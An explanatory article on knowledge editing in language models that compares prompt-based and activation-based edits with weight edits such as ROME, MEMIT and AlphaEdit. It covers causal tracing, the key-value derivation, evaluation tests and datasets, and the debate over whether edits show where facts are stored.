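# Changing what a language model knows: temporary activation edits and permanent weight edits compared

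## What does it mean to change what a language model knows?

Knowledge editing means changing a chosen fact in a trained language model without retraining the model from scratch. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and most of what it can state about the world comes from its training data. Some of that data is wrong, and some goes out of date. Retraining on corrected data is expensive, and a short round of extra training on the correction alone can make the model get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) traces the field to a 2020 paper by Sinitsin and colleagues, who wanted to correct a network's mistake on one input without changing its behaviour on any other input.

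Engineers can change what a language model knows in two broad ways. A weight edit changes some of the numbers in the model file, while an activation edit alters the computation as the model produces an answer. Stating the new fact in the prompt is similar to an activation edit because it also leaves the file unchanged.

### Weights and activations

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block (also known as an MLP) processes each token's vector separately, and the layer adds both results to what was there before. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this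 as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $i$ is the position of the token, $l$ the layer, $a$ the output of attention and $m$ the output of the feed-forward block. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

The feed-forward block is mostly two large matrices:

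$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,z)$$

Here $z$ is a rescaled copy of the block's input and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The matrices $W_{fc}$ and $W_{proj}$ are weights. Training sets their values, which are stored in the model file and are the same for every input. The vectors $h$, $a$ and $m$ are activations, or hidden states, which the model computes for one input and then discards.

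Much of the research on model editing uses two small models, GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion weights and GPT-J with 6 billion. Researchers still use small models. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), which edits facts through activations, reports results on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, and notes that the same internal patterns may not hold in larger or newer models.

### Stored facts and described situations

A language model can get a fact from its training or from its input. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) give an example of each in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*. A model learns in training that bananas are fruits, which holds whatever the prompt is about. It can learn that a certain bottle is now empty only from its input, for example from the sentence "I poured out the bottle". Psycholinguists call what a reader builds in the second case a situation model, which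 *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) describes as a web of entities and relations that the text implies.

Decent evidence suggests that language models build something similar in their activations. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used transcripts of a text adventure game in which, for instance, a player empties a chest by picking up a key, but the text doesn't mention the chest again. They gave two language models, BART and T5, some training on such transcripts, froze them, and then trained a small classifier to predict from the hidden states which statements about each object were now true. The classifier got every statement right for 95.2% of objects (or pairs of objects) with BART and 96.9% with T5, compared with 81.8% for a baseline that used no language model.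 It got the whole state of the game right only about half the time, but the baseline did so less than 2% of the time. Altering the hidden states also changed the text the models then wrote in the way one would predict, so the models were using this information.

Hernandez and colleagues point out that a weight edit can correct a model's background knowledge but not what it has taken, or failed to take, from the prompt. A permanent edit is also unsuitable for a fact that is true only in one story, such as a bottle being empty. Stored facts, like information from the prompt, have to appear in the activations before they can affect an answer. Hernandez and colleagues trained an activation editor on prompts that gave only a person's name, and found that it also helped when the prompt contained a biographical sentence. They take this as a hint that models handle stored knowledge and information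 from the prompt in a unified way.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Editing research needs a narrow definition of a fact, and the usual choice is a triple of subject, relation and object. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" becomes

$$(s, r, o) = (\text{Eiffel Tower},\ \text{is located in the city of},\ \text{Paris})$$

To test whether a model has a fact, researchers turn the fact's subject and relation into a prompt and check whether the model continues with the object, $o$. An edit replaces $o$ with a new object, $o^*$. In the best-known example, Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Researchers can make such a change in three places.

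A user can give a model new information in the prompt, for example by writing "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" before a question. This leaves the weights unchanged. When the model processes the question, attention draws on the earlier sentence, which changes the hidden states from there on. A prompt therefore changes activations indirectly, because the user chooses the words and the model's computation determines how the activations change. Sometimes they change too little. When Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J a sentence from a person's biography and asked for the occupation out of 28 candidates, the model ranked the right one first only 55% of the time. When told that the mathematician Leonhard Euler worked in opera, it still described a mathematician. GPT-J dates from 2021 and was not trained to follow instructions, so the rate is a poor guide to current chat models, but the failure shows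 that a model may not use a fact stated in its prompt.

**In a hidden state.** The question stays as it was, and so do the weights. While the model runs, a piece of outside code waits until the computation reaches a chosen layer at the token "Tower" and adds a vector to the residual stream there:

$$h_i^{(l)} \leftarrow h_i^{(l)} + v$$

Later computations that draw on that position use a representation of the tower with a different property. Hernandez and colleagues derive the vector $v$ from a written description of the new property. In the occupation test, their edit raised GPT-J's accuracy from 55% to 71% when the prompt included the biographical sentence, and from 5% to 66% when it included only the person's name, so the vector largely substituted for the sentence.

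**In a weight matrix.** Here the prompt is again the plain question, and no outside code runs. Meng and colleagues changed a single matrix, the $W_{proj}$ of one middle layer, with a method they named ROME (Rank-One Model Editing):

$$W_{proj} \leftarrow W_{proj} + \Delta W$$

The added matrix $\Delta W$ is the product of one column vector and one row vector, which is about the simplest change that can be made to a matrix. After the edit, GPT-J suggested taking a train to Rome to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, and it placed the tower across from the Vatican. Neither prompt resembled the sentence that specified the edit.

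Those continuations can make the edit look broader than it is. Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, repeated this kind of edit, mostly on GPT-2, and found that it worked only when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When prompted about a famous sight in Rome, the edited model produced text about the Colosseum, and when prompted about Paris, it still placed the Eiffel Tower there. He tried many prompts by hand and gives no tally, but Meng and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in ROME, which edits an association in only one direction, so the reverse statement needs a second edit.

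His post also raises questions that better methods would not answer. If the tower is in Rome, what does "the famous tower in Paris" now refer to, and what changes about the people whose lives were connected to it? The triple does not specify the answers. A person who heard the news would want to know whether somebody had moved the tower or it had always stood in Rome, and would revise different beliefs in each case. Anyone who designs a test of an edit has to make a choice like this for the editor.

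### How to tell whether an edit worked

Six tests recur in the comparison of weight edits and activation edits.

| Test | What it asks | With the Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the model give the new answer to the edited question? | "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" gets "Rome" |
| Generalization | Does it do so when the wording changes? | "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to" gets "Rome" |
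| Portability | Do answers that follow from the new fact change as well? | Asked for the tower's country, the model answers "Italy" |
| Locality | Do unrelated answers stay as they were? | The Louvre remains in Paris |
| Persistence | Does the edit hold over time and after further changes? | The tower is still in Rome after a restart or a hundred more edits |
| Auditability | Can somebody else find the edit, read it and undo it? | An inspector notices the change and can restore Paris |

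Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, define a successful edit with a formula that covers reliability, generalization and locality at once. Let $f_\theta$ be the original model, $f_{\theta_e}$ the edited one, and $(x_e, y_e)$ the edited question with its new answer:

$$f_{\theta_e}(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope} \\ f_\theta(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is out of scope} \end{cases}$$

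The formula does not account for the consequences of an edit. The tower's country should now be Italy, which is neither the new answer ("Rome") nor the old model's answer ("France"). Yao and colleagues therefore added a separate test, portability. They check it by using an alias for the subject, reversing the relation, and asking questions that need one further step. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the usual example, that a model edited to name a new US president should also give that president's party.

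Papers differ in their terms and, more importantly, in how they score edits, which can mislead readers. Mazzia and colleagues note that reliability is also called "efficacy", locality "specificity" and generalization "paraphrase". Yao and colleagues count an edit as reliable if the new answer is the model's top choice. Meng and colleagues count it as effective if the new answer is merely more probable than the old one, so an edit from Paris to Rome would pass if the model gave Rome 2% and Paris 1%. Unedited GPT-2 XL passes this looser test 22.2% of the time. A high score on the edited question is also not enough, because the edit may have changed answers about other subjects. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on one new fact at a time, for 2,000 facts, the new object was more probable than the old one every time. But for neighbouring subjects, the correct answer was more probable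 than the new object in only 10.3% of cases, down from 83.0% before editing.

Three datasets supply most of the test questions:

- zsRE is a set of questions about single relations, such as which country a place is in, with paraphrases written by people.
- CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built, has 21,919 false statements that a model starts out finding unlikely, along with reworded prompts, prompts about neighbouring subjects and prompts for longer text.
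- RippleEdits, from Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, has about 5,000 edits with questions about facts up to two steps away from the edited one.

RippleEdits is the strictest of the three about an edit's consequences. Four of its six criteria require changes. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy, name Rome's mayor as the mayor of its city, place the best-known work of Gustave Eiffel's company in Rome, and do all of this when the tower is called by its French nickname. The other two criteria require facts to stay the same. The tower should keep its height, and where a relation allows several objects, as with a person's siblings, adding one should not remove the others. Cohen and colleagues define an edit's severity as the number of facts it should change. Moving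 the city of Rome to France would be far more severe than moving one tower, because the Colosseum's country and the city's language would also have to change.

The datasets cover the last two tests in the table, persistence and auditability, less well. For persistence, Mazzia and colleagues define "retain rates", which score all earlier edits again after the last edit in the sequence. They list four properties of a good edit: reliability, generality, locality and efficiency. The list does not include auditability.

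### Temporary and permanent

Where a change is stored does not always determine how long it applies, although people usually describe activation edits as temporary and weight edits as permanent.

A steering vector is a vector that outside code adds to the hidden states, as in the second version of the Eiffel Tower edit. It doesn't change the weights, but if an operator's software loads it on every request, the model will place the tower in Rome for every user for as long as the service runs. The same is true of a sentence in a system prompt, the text that an operator places before each conversation. SERAC, one of the methods that Yao and colleagues tested, is built for lasting edits but leaves the original model unchanged. It stores the edits in memory, a classifier compares each input with them, and a second model answers when there is a match. A test like this, which decides for each input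 whether an edit should apply, is called a scope detector.

A weight edit can also be temporary. Anyone who kept a copy of the original file can restore it, which removes the edit and every later one. Researchers do this routinely. Yao and colleagues describe the default test procedure as changing one fact, scoring the model, undoing the change and moving on to the next fact. Most published scores for "permanent" edits therefore describe a model that held only one edit, and only while it was being tested.

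Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, rate prompting and steering as easy to reverse and full fine-tuning as hard. They base these ratings on a qualitative reading of the literature and call them indicative rather than definitive. The contrast is fair for someone who has no backup of the original weights. They also caution that steering can make it harder to work out afterwards what caused a given answer, because an operator can switch it on and off while the system runs.

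Weight edits can also be imprecise. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on many generated documents that take a chosen claim for granted, such as travel guides and news items in which the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. Like ROME, SDF changes the weights. But where ROME computes an update to a selected matrix for one triple, SDF uses ordinary training, which determines which weights change and by how much.

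## How do ROME and MEMIT write a fact into the weights?

ROME changes one matrix in one layer. Meng and colleagues chose the layer with an experiment they call causal tracing. To decide what to write there, they treated the matrix as a lookup table, in which one vector stands for the Eiffel Tower and another for the information stored about it. They then worked out how to give the tower a new entry while disturbing the other entries as little as possible. Two later methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, treat the matrix in the same way but solve for the update differently.

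### Causal tracing

Causal tracing measures how much each hidden state contributes when a model recalls a fact. It runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the researchers record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The later layers then have little information about which building the prompt names, and "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
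3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the computation proceed.

The indirect effect of a hidden state $h$ is the probability of the correct object $o$ that its restoration brings back:

$$\text{IE}(h) = P(o \mid \text{noise},\ h \text{ restored}) - P(o \mid \text{noise})$$

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise cut the average probability of the correct object by 18.6 percentage points, from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 of those points on average. Restoring states in the last layers at the very end of the prompt also had a large effect, which was expected because the model produces its answer from them. The effect in the middle layers at the subject's last token was a new finding.

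Meng and colleagues then tested which kind of block was responsible. They restored only feed-forward outputs, or only attention outputs, across ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single block's output had a negligible effect. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. In another test, they restored a hidden state but froze the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, which suggests that these states matter because later feed-forward blocks use them.

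In the proposed mechanism, when the model processes the last token of "Eiffel Tower", feed-forward blocks in the middle layers add what the model has learned about the tower to the residual stream. Attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. This is the average pattern, and individual facts can differ. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player".

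Causal tracing is a kind of activation edit, because it overwrites a hidden state during a run. It shows which activations carry information about a fact, but inferring which weights store the fact requires further argument.

### Keys and values

The feed-forward block computes an intermediate vector, $\sigma(W_{fc}\,z)$, and multiplies it by $W_{proj}$. Meng and colleagues call the intermediate vector a key, $k$, and the block's output a value, $v$. With $W$ short for $W_{proj}$,

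$$v = Wk$$

If the columns of a matrix $K$ are all the keys the model has learned, and the columns of $V$ are the matching values, training should have found a $W$ for which $WK \approx V$. Such a $W$ is called a linear associative memory. Unlike a lookup table, it stores all its key-value pairs in the same weights, and similar keys return similar values.

To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME needs one key and one value. The key should represent the tower in any context, but the vector at "Tower" depends partly on the words before it. ROME therefore has the model generate 50 random snippets of 2 to 10 tokens, puts each in front of "Eiffel Tower", and averages the keys at "Tower".

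The key cannot depend on later words, because these models process text from left to right. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower has a height of" therefore produce the same key at "Tower", and both prompts will get the new value. That value has to encode the new location without disrupting the other facts the model recalls about the tower.

ROME finds such a value by trial and error, using gradient descent. The researchers run the model on the prompt $p$, "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", with a random snippet $x_j$ in front. They overwrite the block's output at "Tower" with a trial vector $v$, and adjust $v$ to minimize

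$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{v}(o^* \mid x_j + p)\;+\;D_{KL}\big(P_{v}(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $P_v$ gives the model's probabilities with the trial vector in place, and $P$ gives them without it. The first term falls as "Rome" becomes more probable. The second term measures how far the model's predictions have moved on a different prompt $p'$, "Eiffel Tower is a". This discourages vectors that make the model stop describing the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

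So far, the researchers have an activation edit that makes the model answer "Rome", but they haven't changed any weights. The remaining step is to change $W$ so that it produces $v$ without the edit.

### Deriving the update

The derivation starts from the assumption that the original $W$ is the best possible fit to the stored pairs, meaning that it minimizes the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Any such matrix satisfies

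$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

The new matrix $\hat{W}$ should also fit the old pairs as well as possible, but it must satisfy $\hat{W}k = v$ exactly. Minimizing an error under a constraint like this is a standard problem, which a Lagrange multiplier solves. The multiplier is an unknown column vector $\Lambda$, and it adds one term to the condition above:

$$\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k^T$$

Write $C$ for $KK^T$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k^T$, and therefore

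$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^T$$

To find $\Lambda$, multiply both sides by $k$ and set the result equal to $v$. This gives $\Lambda = (v - Wk)/(k^T C^{-1} k)$, and the complete update is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

The column vector $v - Wk$ is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix currently returns. The row vector $(C^{-1}k)^T$ determines how much of that difference each input receives. The denominator is a number that scales the update so that the edited key receives the full difference. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the update's rank-one form (a column times a row) can reveal which layer was edited.

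For any other key $q$, the output moves by $v - Wk$ multiplied by

$$s(q) = \frac{k^T C^{-1} q}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

The matrix $C$ protects other facts. Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned in training, so the researchers estimate $C$ from the keys the model computes on a sample of Wikipedia text. $C$ is large in directions where ordinary text produces many or long keys, so multiplying by $C^{-1}$ makes the update weak in those directions. Of all the changes to $W$ that send $k$ to $v$, this update causes the smallest total squared change in the outputs for the sampled keys.

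### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that keys and values have only two coordinates, that $W$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix, and that the edit should send the key $k = (1, 0)$ to the value $v = (0, 2)$. The identity matrix returns $(1,0)$ for this key, so the missing difference is $v - Wk = (-1, 2)$. The update and the new matrix are

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

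| Key | Output before | Output after | Share of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 100% |
| (0, 1), at a right angle to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0% |
| (0.8, 0.6), overlapping with it | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 2.2) | 80% |

The shift in the last row can be helpful or harmful, depending on what the overlapping key represents. If it represents the Eiffel Tower in an unusual sentence, the output should shift fully, and 80% may be enough to produce "Rome". If it represents the Louvre, the output should not shift at all, and 80% may make the model place the museum in Rome too. The matrix's output depends only on the two numbers, so the shift is the same in both cases. Overlap between keys therefore causes both generalization and leakage (changes to facts that should have stayed the same).

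A different $C$ changes which keys the edit affects. Suppose that the key $(0.8, 0.6)$ turns up nine more times in the sampled text. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 6.76 & 4.32 \\ 4.32 & 4.24 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k = \begin{pmatrix} 0.424 \\ -0.432 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited key still receives the full shift, while the share for $(0.8, 0.6)$ falls from 80% to 19%. But the key $(0,1)$, which the first edit left alone, now receives 102% of the shift in the opposite direction. The edit protects common keys at the expense of rare ones. If the common key was a wording that the edit should reach, protecting it also reduces generalization.

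Real keys have thousands of coordinates, so unrelated keys can overlap far less. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL one fact at a time, the new object was more probable than the old one for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For neighbouring subjects, the correct object was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. So a subject's keys in different sentences seem to overlap much more with each other than with the keys of its neighbours. In one example, they changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, the same wrong answer it gave before the edit.

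The probabilities don't measure everything a reader would notice. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME to text from models edited with fine-tuning that limits how far each weight can move. They were 1.8 times more likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

### Many facts at once

ROME's exact constraint suits a single fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT to edit thousands of facts. MEMIT drops the constraint and finds the best compromise between old and new associations. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as the main difference between the two methods' objectives.

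Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of the facts to be edited and the columns of $V_1$ their new values. MEMIT minimizes the squared error on the old pairs plus the squared error on the new ones, which leads to

$$\Delta W = R\,K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

$R$ collects the missing differences, one column for each fact. $C_0$ serves the same purpose as $C$ in ROME, but includes a multiplier $\lambda$ that the researchers choose. A larger $\lambda$ gives old associations more weight, so it protects them better but writes the new facts less completely.

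In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, MEMIT's formula sends $(1,0)$ to $(0.5, 1)$, which is only halfway to the target. For a single fact in a single layer, the update points in the same direction as ROME's but is smaller. With many facts, the term $K_1K_1^T$ also accounts for overlaps among the new keys. If two edited subjects have similar keys but need different values, MEMIT's update is a compromise between them, whereas ROME would write one fact and then partly disturb it when writing the other.

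MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers to keep the change to any one matrix small, since earlier work had found that smaller changes do less damage. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, a range the researchers chose with causal tracing. For each fact, they first find the vector that makes the model give the new answer when added to the hidden state at layer 8 on the subject's last token. They then edit the layers in ascending order, starting with layer 3, which they edit to supply a sixth of this vector. Because this changes every later activation, they run the model again before editing layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing. They edit layer 5 to supply a quarter of the new remainder, and so on up to layer 8, which they edit to supply all that is left.

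With 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT made the new object more probable than the old one 98.9% of the time. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, did so 50.2% of the time, and its scores had begun to decline at 32 edits. The comparison slightly favors MEMIT because it received all the facts in one batch. When edits are made one at a time, MEMIT also damages other facts more and more, according to *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024).

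### Keeping the update away from protected directions

MEMIT treats damage to old facts as a cost to weigh against success on the new ones. AlphaEdit tries to rule the damage out. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts as the columns of a matrix $K_0$, and look for directions that these keys don't use. They then build a projection matrix $P$, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in the unused directions and removes the rest. Since $PK_0 = 0$, any update of the form $\Delta P$ leaves the protected outputs where they were:

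$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

Within that limit, AlphaEdit solves for the new facts much as MEMIT does:

$$\Delta W = R\,K_1^T P\,(K_pK_p^T P + K_1K_1^T P + I)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_p$ are the keys of earlier edits. The update includes them so that a new batch of facts disturbs the previous batches as little as possible. The identity matrix $I$ keeps the update from growing too large.

The two-dimensional example also shows a drawback of this method. If $(0.8, 0.6)$ is a protected key, the only unused direction is $(0.6, -0.8)$. An update confined to that direction can still send $(1,0)$ all the way to $(0,2)$, but it also shifts the output for the unprotected key $(0,1)$ by 133% as much, in the opposite direction. Protecting a second key that isn't a multiple of the first would leave no unused direction and make the edit impossible.

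Real layers come close to this problem because the sample has 100,000 keys, many more than the number of coordinates in each key. Fang and colleagues note that completely unused directions are rare, so they count a direction as unused if the keys barely extend along it (an eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^T$ below 0.01). The paper proves that protected outputs stay the same, but with this approximation they stay only almost the same. The proof also doesn't cover facts outside the sample. After 2,000 edits with their method, Llama 3 (8B) still gave the correct answer the higher probability for neighbouring subjects in 67.9% of cases, compared with 89.5% before editing and 51.6% after editing with MEMIT.

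The table below shows the original papers' results for GPT-J on CounterFact. A new answer counts as a success if it is more probable than the old one. The last column gives the unedited model's score in brackets.

| Method | Number of edits | Edited prompt | Reworded prompts | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (2022) | one at a time | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% (83.0%) |
| MEMIT (2022) | 10,000 in one batch | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% (83.5%) |
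| AlphaEdit (2024) | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% (83.1%) |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods because the number of edits differs so much between them. In a direct comparison at 2,000 edits, Fang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit scored 33 points higher than MEMIT on edited prompts in Llama 3, but only about one point higher in GPT-J.

These results come from models that are now old. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, matched AlphaEdit's CounterFact probabilities to within about a point on the original three models, but the edited models often generated incoherent text. They could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this. AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, but on Gemma-2-2B it succeeded on only 45% of edited prompts. They suspect this is because Gemma rescales the feed-forward block's output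 before adding it to the residual stream, so a change to the matrix no longer has the effect that the formula assumes. By 5,000 edits, AlphaEdit no longer worked reliably on any of the four models they tested with that many edits.

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

ROME's success looked like good evidence that the middle feed-forward blocks store facts. Causal tracing had pointed to these blocks, and editing one of them changed the fact. Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every layer of GPT-2 XL and found that edits generalized best around layer 18, close to where tracing effects peaked.

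That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether its result holds for individual facts. They traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then edited it separately at nine layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is strongest.

Tracing results barely helped predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default for GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Edits also worked on many facts whose strongest tracing effects were outside the range of layers that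 ROME and MEMIT edit.

ROME achieved over 96% of the maximum possible gain in the new object's probability at every layer except the last. This may have left little variation to explain, and much of what "choice of layer" explains may be that the last layer is a bad place to edit. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, zsRE questions and other editing methods. They also tried tasks where location ought to matter more, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The most that tracing explained was an extra 3.2% of the variation, on an artificial task built to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject.

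Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact, depending on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the Eiffel Tower's location traced to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. An edit meant to hold for all three wordings cannot follow the trace for each.

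Later results vary with the kind of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing effects correlated strongly with edit success in LLaDA (0.98) but much less in Dream (0.33). In models that process speech, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at locations with stronger tracing effects. Both papers compare layers rather than individual facts, so they don't contradict Hase and colleagues. For ordinary language models, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) considers the objection confirmed and proposes choosing layers by gradients instead. Some researchers still choose layers by causal tracing, as in *Moir* (2026).

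The feed-forward blocks may not be the main site of recall in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) disabled different blocks and found that early attention layers mattered most in LLaMA 3.2-3B and most Qwen models. But an edit can apparently still work well outside the main site of recall. When Suresh and Hariharan used AlphaEdit, which edits feed-forward matrices, on LLaMA 3.2-3B, it succeeded on 97% of edited prompts after 2,000 edits.

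Wang and Veitch (2025) make a more general argument in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that make up its attention blocks). Earlier work had made the model more truthful by adding a vector at the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Wang and Veitch first repeated this and found that these 16 heads worked far better than random ones, which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness has a specific location in the model.

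Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple vector with the best edit they could find by training, still confined to 16 heads. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning attention weights throughout the model, but so did editing random heads. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five worked equally well. None of the five had stood out in the original search. They conclude that a successful edit at some location is little or no evidence that the model encodes the behaviour there.

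Their experiment studied a broad tendency and attention heads, so it doesn't test ROME directly. But ROME also optimizes its value vector until the model gives the desired answer. With that much freedom, the optimizer can probably find a vector that works at many layers, and Hase and colleagues' results suggest that it does.

The localization claim covered the kind of block, the layers and the token. The part about the token has held up best. Edits at the subject's last token work better on average than edits elsewhere in the prompt. Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with that discovery, although they add that nobody had tested it fact by fact. Early-to-middle feed-forward layers remain a sensible place to edit in GPT-style models, but the evidence comes from comparing the results of edits at different layers.

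There is much less evidence that an edit replaces a fact at the place where the model stored it. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If they are right, a model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome can pass every test of the new location and still have the association with Paris elsewhere in its weights.

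## How can an answer be changed without changing the weights?

ROME first finds an activation edit that works and then writes it into a matrix. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and supply the change again for every question, either through the prompt or through code that alters hidden states while the model runs. With ROME, the overlap between keys determines how strongly the edit affects each question. With the other methods, a user, a fixed rule or a scope detector has to determine which questions the edit applies to, and this is much of what makes them difficult.

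### Stating the fact in the prompt

The simplest form of in-context editing puts the new fact before the question. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses this form and notes that the fact can be worded in any way, whereas MEMIT requires a specific structure.

A model has to determine which questions a new fact in its prompt affects, and older models do this badly. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-J on 2,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time. With the new fact in the prompt, the new object was more probable than the old one for 91.0% of paraphrases. For questions about neighbouring subjects, with the fact still in the prompt, the correct object was more probable than the new one in only 37.9% of cases, down from 83.2% without the fact. For example, such a model will often put the Louvre in Rome after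 being given the false fact that the Eiffel Tower is there. It seems to copy the new object whatever the question is. A much larger model, OPT with 175 billion weights, did no better (32.3%), although current chat models may well behave differently.

Zheng and colleagues' own method, IKE (in-context knowledge editing), adds worked examples about other facts, which they call demonstrations. Suppose that a demonstration's new fact is "Big Ben is in Oslo". It can then take one of these forms:

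- A copy demonstration repeats the fact's own wording, "Big Ben is in", and answers "Oslo".
- An update demonstration changes the wording, "To visit Big Ben, fly to", and also answers "Oslo".
- A retain demonstration asks about something else, "Tower Bridge is in", and keeps the original answer, "London".

For each edit, a search program picks 32 demonstrations whose facts resemble the edited one. The model processes all of them, then the new fact, then the question. Zheng and colleagues also removed each kind of demonstration in turn:

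| Prompt given to GPT-J | Edited question | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 16.2% | 15.9% | 83.2% |
| New fact, no demonstrations | 99.7% | 91.0% | 37.9% |
| IKE, 32 demonstrations | 100% | 95.2% | 77.0% |
| IKE without copy | 100% | 96.9% | 73.9% |
| IKE without update | 100% | 73.8% | 83.4% |
| IKE without retain | 100% | 99.8% | 11.5% |

Copy demonstrations have little effect, because the model copies without examples. Retain demonstrations matter most for locality. Removing them lowers the score for neighbouring subjects below what the model gets with no demonstrations, because every remaining example has the new object as its answer. The demonstrations also have to resemble the edited fact. When Zheng and colleagues picked them at random, the score for neighbouring subjects fell from 77.0% to 45.0%.

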